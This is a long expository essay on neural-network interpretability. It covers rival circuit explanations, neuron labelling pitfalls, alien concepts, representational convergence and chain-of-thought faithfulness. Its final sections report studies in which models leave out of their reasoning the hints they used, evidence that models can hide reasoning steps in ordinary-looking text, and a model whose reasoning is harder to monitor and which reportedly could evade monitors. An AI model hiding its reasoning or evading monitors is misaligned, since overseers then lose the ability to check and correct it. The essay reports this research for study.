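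Rival explanations also occur among small groups of neurons. In a demonstration published by Goodfire, removing 18 neurons connected with *The Lion King* made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have only 4,096 subsets each.

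Answering the riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 26 of 32 tests with riddles of this kind, the model then began its answer with the intermediate name. For the *Lion King* riddle, four neurons were enough in one model, while the others needed seven and eight. The full group made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of the tests. In 17 of these, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and could each produce that preference alone. An interpreter who found only one of these subsets could have mistaken it for the place where the model works out the answer.

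Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without representing what it seems to represent. A small model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions, which is consistent with the neurons storing facts about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on the neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they held information specific to Paris or Stockholm.

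### A map that fits any network

In most networks, a variable such as "a and b" may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use training to locate it. They choose an algorithm and train a reversible map, φ, that turns a list of activations h into new coordinates φ(h), some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. To intervene, they replace those coordinates with the ones from another input, turn the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ until the network's answers match the algorithm's.

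Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
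4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input exactly, so the map can use them to produce whatever value the algorithm would have computed, even if the network never computes it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can supply activations that make the later layers give the required answer, so the map in effect carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

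This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its match with the algorithm was nearly perfect throughout.

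The maps had limits. On a different task, an algorithm that starts by copying its first input never scored much above 50%, probably because the map was too small. The map also did badly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

A match means something only if the interpreter assumes something about how the network stores information. The usual assumption is that φ is linear, and in these experiments a linear φ could only rotate or reflect the space of activations. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption for this reason but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have done part of the computation.

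The assumption is reasonable on present evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found small networks that do. The circle of weekdays fits the assumption because it lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much a linear map may stretch the activations, which prevents it from amplifying a faint trace into a strong signal. But an interpreter who accepts only linear maps will miss any variable that a model stores in another way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that an algorithm can agree exactly with a network under interventions without showing where each variable is. Locating the variables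 requires a separate block of the network for each one.

### Labels that seem to fit

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, which can mislead them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this method on BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active for historical events, mostly in sentences that began with a date. In novels, it was most active for sentences about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

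Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. Sets from randomly chosen directions had patterns about as often as sets from neurons, in 27 of 33 cases.

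Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will often resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to another.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied may not have this problem. They were selected for making a particular next word more likely, and the examples came from a mixture of many kinds of text. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misread if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT result also doesn't directly contradict the recent evidence that MLP neurons are legible, because the "neurons" in that study were single entries in the list of numbers that BERT's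 last layer produces. The result mainly shows the risk of labelling any part of a model using examples from one narrow collection of text.

A sparse autoencoder can produce readable features even when there is little to explain. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature from examples, then used the label to judge whether marked words in other texts really activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

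A random network preserves much of the information in its input, and the input already contains words that people can name. A feature that is active only for the word "Tuesday" therefore gets a good score whether or not the network has learned anything about Tuesdays. To address this, Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words.

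Other comparisons were more favorable to the autoencoders. In earlier work by Anthropic, scores separated trained from random versions of a one-layer language model, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something extra in a trained model, not that there is nothing extra they can find.

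### Agreement at every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it matches the model's outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where xᵢ is the model's list of activations at that layer and sᵢ is the list that the explanation predicts. The two XOR algorithms are both behaviourally faithful to the small network, but they compute different things along the way.

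The stricter standard removes some of the rivals that Méloux and colleagues counted. Labelling the neuron with activations of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 an "or" neuron or an "and" neuron predicts only which side of a cut-off each activation falls on. The description "half the number of inputs that are on" predicts the activations themselves, so it is more faithful than either label.

An explanation can meet the faithfulness standard on some inputs and fail it on others, as a label for neuron 221 based on Quora would. A complete record of the model's arithmetic meets the standard perfectly, but that doesn't make it a useful explanation.

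Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each model has a single ideal explanation, and they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to argue that researchers can approach it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation predicts a model's activations layer by layer, even under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the model worked in a very different way.

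How remarkable it is for an explanation to pass the tests depends on how hard they are. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so tens of thousands of readings could pass without this being remarkable. The trigonometric account of the addition network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi give as an example of a faithful explanation, passed tests on 12,769 inputs and under interventions, which makes it much harder to match by luck. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to support a claim of faithfulness.

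They also argue that explanations are *theory-laden*, meaning they depend on the concepts and assumptions an interpreter starts with. Sparse autoencoders depend on such assumptions too, although they may seem to find features in a model's activations without them. The penalty used in training is based on the assumption that only a few features matter for any given input, and the decoder is based on the assumption that each feature is a direction. A popular version keeps only the strongest features, on the assumption that weak ones are seldom important.

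These assumptions affect what the interpreter finds, which is why an autoencoder can miss the circle of weekdays. The labels add another assumption, because they come from a human vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that no method can in general separate the underlying factors in data without assuming something about them. But an interpreter can state her assumptions and check whether another set leads to the same explanation.

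### Which rivals a test can remove

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1. The table compares the possible circuits when X is 1, with any part outside the circuit fixed at 0.

| Circuit | Output | After setting A to 0 | After setting B to 0 |
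|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B (the whole system) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits give the right output, so testing outputs can't separate them. Preferring the simplest account discards the correct circuit and leaves the two wrong ones tied. Setting one part at a time shows which one is correct. Simplicity still helps rule out explanations that are long because they memorise, such as a map complicated enough to fit a random network. In the XOR experiments, though, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

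Interventions rule out rival explanations that match the model only when it runs undisturbed. They don't help when an explanation can use an unrestricted map, since training can fit the map to the interventions as well. They can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the model normally works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation could still predict and control the model. Copying activations from other real inputs, as Yavuz did, reduces the risk of creating such a state. It also exposes neurons that the model needs but that carry no information specific to the question.

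Testing predictions on new data rules out explanations that fit only the original sample. New names exposed the overfitted map, and a second collection of text would expose a bad label for neuron 221. But no new input can distinguish two XOR algorithms, because they give the same outputs for all four possible inputs.

Checking whether several methods agree can rule out a result that one method created by itself, which is why Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against several criteria. But the methods need to make different assumptions, because two methods that both look for single directions may miss the same circular structure. Running the same method on a random network is a more specific check, because it shows how much of a result comes from the text or the method itself.

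Some rival explanations may remain after all of this, and Méloux and colleagues question whether that always matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Likewise, someone who only wants a model to answer "Simba" can use any group of neurons that works. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about every group that produces it, because if she disables only pathway A, pathway B will keep producing the same output.

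## Concepts that models may have and people lack

Most of the explanations so far have used concepts that people already had, such as "Texas", "or" and "opening bracket". Even the addition network's odd method turned out to be school trigonometry. But a model could use a concept that its interpreters lack. Comparing possible labels wouldn't help them then, because none of the labels would be right.

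### Unfamiliar and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the concepts that a machine has and people lack into *unfamiliar concepts*, which people could learn, and *alien* concepts, which people could not grasp even with good teaching and tools.

Some unfamiliar concepts are much harder to learn than others. Russian speakers have separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and an English speaker can learn the distinction in a minute. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI might represent the world, gives the example of a present-day physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. The lessons would take years, but electronics is not alien, because people with much the same brains later learned it. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts from the program AlphaZero, so those concepts are not alien either. There is no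 agreed example of an alien concept, and the strong form of Explanatory Optimism implies that no important ones exist.

Even the concepts that people and machines seem to share may not match exactly. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation followed how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that what the neuron tracks probably differs systematically from what people call sentiment, in ways nobody has worked out. Someone who calls it "sentiment" is unlikely to look for the differences.

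Suppose researchers find a feature and nobody can say what it stands for. It may stand for a familiar concept that they missed because they looked at too narrow a collection of text. It may stand for an unfamiliar concept, or an alien one. Or it may stand for nothing, like the transistors in the 6502 chip whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen without helping to set it.

Further attempts at translation can show that a concept isn't alien, if somebody learns it and can use it to predict the model. Repeated failure wouldn't prove that the concept is alien, because a better teacher might still succeed. Proving that would take an argument about what people can ever learn, like McGinn's disputed argument about consciousness.

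### Finding a representation before naming it

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed a research plan based on their distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. They are looking for *xeno-representations*, distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people can't adequately relate to any concept they have. The term covers both unfamiliar and alien concepts, and a representation stops being "xeno" once people learn the concept.

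Researchers usually choose a concept, such as refusal, and look for it in the model. Pierucci and colleagues would begin with a pattern in the model and leave its meaning until last. A candidate has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of what it stands for, although the structure itself is stable.

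The second criterion needs controls, because almost any large change to a model's activations will change its output. Researchers should compare the altered model's output with the unaltered model's output on the same input, and with the output after pushing the activations equally far in a random direction. They should also check that the text hasn't simply become less fluent, and repeat the test with reworded prompts and in other contexts.

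Removing a structure is also difficult, because setting it to zero may not mean it is absent. On the circle of weekdays, for example, zero is the centre, a state the model may never reach with real text. Researchers therefore have to justify the value they replace the structure with.

They also need fresh data for the final test. Someone who checks 1,000 candidates against 20 kinds of behaviour makes 20,000 comparisons, and a test with a 1% rate of false alarms would produce about 200 "discoveries" by chance. Pierucci and colleagues recommend exploring on one set of data, fixing the procedure and then testing on another. They suggest weighing the result with a Bayes factor,

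BF = P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)

where D is the data, H₀ attributes the changes to context and general disruption, and H₁ adds an effect specific to the candidate. A value of 20 means that the data are 20 times as probable if the specific effect exists.

A structure in a model can cause behaviour that makes no sense to people. For example, it might make it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. Anyone can measure that effect without knowing why a model would produce it.

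A point in a model's activation space is a candidate for a concept only if it has stable and specific effects on later computation. If z_A is the model's state for "love" and z_B is its state for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the halfway point (z_A + z_B)/2 exists whether or not the model ever uses it, so its existence alone does not make it a candidate.

In a more plausible example, a single feature is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all four, but the feature might respond to a more exact relation that people have never noticed. All the examples that Pierucci and colleagues give are hypothetical, and they report no confirmed xeno-representation.

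Confirming such a concept would be harder than Pierucci and colleagues' three criteria suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, set a different standard for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property Z. The pattern must carry information about Z, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model treat an input as having Z when the input lacks it. Nobody can test for that kind of mistake without knowing what Z is. A candidate could therefore meet all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria and have a specific effect without representing anything. Their third criterion also depends on the interpreters available today, so meeting it cannot show that a concept is alien.

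### Why searches mostly find human concepts

Neural networks could represent an enormous range of things, yet researchers keep finding concepts that people already have. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why, in such a large universe, nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. They think the way researchers search for concepts explains much of why they keep finding familiar ones.

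One popular method contrasts two sets of examples. To find a direction for refusal, researchers collect the activations for requests that the model refuses and for requests that it answers, and compute

v = (average activation when refusing) − (average activation when answering)

The resulting direction may capture refusal well or badly, but the method can't find a direction for something nobody thought to contrast. Probes have the same limitation, as in the Othello experiment. Methods for finding a "persona", such as a tendency to flatter, begin with a description of the trait in ordinary language.

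Sparse autoencoders can find features without labels. But researchers commonly judge the results by whether people can give the features sensible names. This test again favours human concepts, and it would not show whether a model also has concepts that people lack.

The failure to find xeno-representations so far is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Training, as well as search bias, can make models look familiar inside. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and companies then train them further on human instructions and preferences, so one would expect them to acquire many human concepts. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B started from neurons rather than a list of concepts, and it left few of the poles unexplained. The unexplained poles would be a natural place to look for xeno-representations. The explained ones may also be worth rechecking, because a human label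 can fit most of the time even when the model's concept is slightly different.

### Sperm whale codas

Biologists have mapped the structure of sperm whale calls in detail, but they don't know what the calls mean. The whales exchange *codas*, bursts of 3 to 40 clicks that usually last less than two seconds. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan of about 400 whales. The recordings were made between 2005 and 2018 and included at least 60 individuals.

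Earlier researchers had sorted this clan's codas into 21 fixed types. Sharma and colleagues instead described each coda by four features. The timings in the table are made up for illustration.

| Feature | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Divide each gap between clicks by the length of the whole coda | Gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Tempo | Add up the gaps and see which typical length the total is close to | The same coda lasts 0.8 seconds; gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 have the same rhythm but last 1.2 seconds |
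| Rubato | Follow small changes in length from one coda to the next | 0.80, then 0.83, then 0.86 seconds |
| Ornamentation | Look for an extra click at the end that neighbouring codas lack | A six-click coda among five-click ones |

They found 18 types of rhythm. Combining the four features gives nearly ten times as many distinguishable codas as the old list.

Consecutive codas from one whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for random pairs of the same type, so the small changes were not just noise. When two whales overlapped, their codas also matched in length more closely than chance would predict. Sharma and colleagues concluded that whales perceive and control rubato. Ornaments appeared in about 4% of codas. They were more common at the beginnings and ends of a whale's sequences, and another whale was more likely to join in or fall silent after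 an ornament.

In 2026 Andrew Cordivari retested these claims on the same data, using preregistered tests. His paper, *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, confirms that rubato is a real pattern. The lengths of nearby codas from different whales varied together, with a correlation of 0.30. But randomised data in which the whales had no influence on one another produced the same correlation, so the correlation isn't evidence that whales use rubato to communicate. The result for ornaments was weaker still, because they favoured the edges of sequences only when a silence of 10 to 15 seconds counted as the end of a sequence.

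Cordivari also questioned the picture of whales taking turns in conversation. Only 13.6% of successive codas fitted Sharma and colleagues' definition of turn-taking, compared with 23.4% expected by chance. The whales tended either to overlap or to wait longer. (This assumes that they were within about 750 metres of each other on average, because sound takes time to travel between them.)

Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) report in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* that codas also differ in which frequencies are strong, much as vowels do in speech. They argue that these differences combine freely with the timing of the clicks. Simms (2026) reports in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'* that sperm whales in the Mediterranean may be splitting into two groups with their own dialects.

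None of this reveals what a coda means. Sharma and colleagues compared codas with the codas around them, not with what the whales were doing at the time, so they had less evidence than Quine's linguist, who saw the rabbit. A newer study does connect codas with the whales' surroundings. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several Caribbean whales shortened the gaps between clicks around vessels and used one click pattern more than another. The study came from Project CETI, which aims to translate the whales' communication (National Geographic, *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, 2026). Even so, the whales might be giving a warning or just making themselves heard over the noise.

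The codas clearly meet the first of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria, but recordings alone can't meet the second. Researchers who study an AI model aren't limited to recordings, so they have a much better chance of working out what a structure does.

### Patterns in images that people don't notice

Image classifiers give the best-known evidence that machines use patterns people don't. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels of photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a classifier gave a different answer, such as "cat" for a dog. They relabelled each picture with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on these pictures alone. The training set looked mislabelled to people, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that are associated with cats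 in real photographs but that people don't notice.

Later results make these patterns look less important. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that they were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests that the patterns are shortcuts for classifying pictures that have little value for anything else. In the same year Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, so human vision may be somewhat sensitive to the patterns.

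Hewitt and colleagues cite altered inputs like these as one reason the gap between human and machine concepts won't close as models improve. They also expect machines with superhuman abilities to widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what those machines do. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody has yet understood the general concept behind it. But superhuman ability doesn't always require new concepts. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and it uses only mathematics that people can learn.

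*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the kind of concept. A weak classifier may recognise dogs by a confused mixture of clues, and a better one by features closer to those people use. According to the essay, an even better classifier probably would not use a very different method, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog. The essay predicts that machines' concepts will differ more from people's in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. It also predicts that machines will invent concepts for particular purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

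In the essay, "alien" means very different from ours, which includes concepts people could learn. The evidence from mathematics so far involves results people can follow. Pierucci and colleagues note that when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument.

### Whether models converge

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect less divergence between the concepts of models and people. It holds that some features of the world are so useful that almost any intelligent system will learn to represent them. For example, a gas has far too many molecules to track, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that matters to anything outside the container. A system that predicts what the gas will do therefore benefits from representing temperature,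 whatever the system is made of.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It says that as AI models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions:

1. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
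2. For each picture, find the 10 others whose activations are most similar in the vision model.
3. For its caption, find the 10 nearest in the language model.
4. Count how many of the 10 are the same, and average over all the pairs.

Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues found that language models with better scores on language tasks shared more neighbours with vision models. They reported a weaker trend on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

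Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can rise without any real convergence. CKA tends to give higher scores to models with longer lists of activations, even when the lists are random. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is the best of 768 comparisons if one model has 24 layers and the other has 32.

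To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they had a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They converted each original score s, where 1 is a perfect match, into

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and a score below the threshold becomes zero.

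Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

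Even the local agreement is quite coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same for both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Agreement between pairs of vision models held steady as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when Koepke and colleagues counted more neighbours in larger collections, up to 10,000 out of a million.

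Shi, Han and colleagues reopened the question of global convergence in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They showed that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the corrected CKA scores still rose with model size. They also attribute the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the test, because the 10 nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and so test finer distinctions.

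The evidence therefore supports agreement between models on broad categories, but gives little support for agreement on fine detail across pictures and text. Whether whole representations converge is still open. A shared grouping also does not show what the groups stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent convergence may reflect accidental correlations. The models also learned from photographs people took and text people wrote, so their agreement could come partly from human habits rather than from the world.

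All of these tests compare models with other models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on the same concept while people still lacked it. The altered photographs may be a real example. A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others too, and Ilyas and colleagues suggested that this happens because separately trained classifiers learn the same patterns. Testing a second classifier could then confirm that a pattern is there, but it wouldn't explain the pattern to a person.

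## Reasoning that is not put into words

An interpreter who can't name every concept inside a model might read what the model writes instead. Many current models write out their working in ordinary language, as a *chain of thought*, before answering a difficult question. For example, a model asked whether a train will arrive before noon might write down the distance, divide it by the speed and add the result to the departure time. A reader can follow this without probes or sparse autoencoders.

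The text is also part of the computation, because a model writes one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written that the journey takes two and a half hours, it can use that figure in the next step. Some calculations need more steps than the model has layers, and writing down intermediate results lets the model continue.

A model computes each token in its activations, but the reader sees only the token that comes out. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token gives the reader at most about 16 bits of information (log₂ 50,000), while a list of 4,096 activations of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Some reasoning never reaches the text. In an example on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inner workings of models, the open model Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing any reasoning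 first, although it has to connect webs to spiders to do so.

### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can check a chain of thought for missing steps by adding something that could influence the model's answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

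Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites these figures and reports a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. It worked as follows:

1. Ask each model 498 questions without a hint.
2. Pick a wrong answer at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought relies on the hint.

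Five kinds of hint produced 10,276 such cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search and had a panel of three other models judge those where the search found nothing.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
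|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention that opinion and still present the answer as an independent conclusion.

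Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's. The increase doesn't show that the model became more open, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the studies. Anthropic has also said that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less than Anthropic's earlier models did, which leaves fewer cases to judge.

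Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, because the answer reveals much less than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but an answer may leave out most of the working simply because it is short.

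*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the standard these tests use, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to reconsider option C, and it finds a good argument it had missed. If it writes down that argument and its answer depends on it, the text is incomplete but not false. Some switches to the hinted option may also be accidental, because any added text can change an answer.

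A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. According to Young's review, they found that the answer depends on the text to substantially different degrees in different tasks. The review also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be very useful for monitoring. For example, someone checking whether a model plans to delete a file needs to see the plan but not all the reasoning that led to it.

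### Reasoning text that is harder to read

A chain of thought is also useful only if people can understand it. Roger and Greenblatt showed that language models can encode reasoning steps in text that looks ordinary to human readers. OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, but that model's reasoning is harder to monitor for other reasons.

According to the news site Forkast, Astra uses a technique called *recurrent depth*, and its internal traces are much less legible than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A recurrent-depth model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. If 40 of a model's 60 layers run four times each, the model takes 180 steps per token instead of 60. It can use the extra steps for work it would otherwise have had to write down. The intermediate results stay in vectors,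 which people can't read directly.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can reveal what it is doing. The decline holds at most lengths of output. Forkast reports that chain-of-thought controllability, roughly a model's ability to write its reasoning in the way someone tells it to, rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request can also keep things out of it. OpenAI accepts that Astra could evade its monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. The company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

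It is unclear how much performance improved in exchange for this loss of readability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But OpenAI attributes the result to several years of changes to the model's training, and a single score isn't enough to isolate the effect of recurrence.

### The Jacobian lens

If the text leaves out a step, an interpreter has to look for it in the activations. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a way to translate activations into lists of words that the model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The method has four steps:

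1. Take the activation h at some layer ℓ and token position t. Compute how a small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that position and at every later one.
2. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 different texts:
 J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t.
3. To read a new activation h from layer ℓ, compute softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)). Here "norm" rescales the list, W_U is the model's own table for turning a final-layer list into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
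4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

A change to an activation may affect the output in ways peculiar to one text. Averaging across texts keeps the change's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, now or later.

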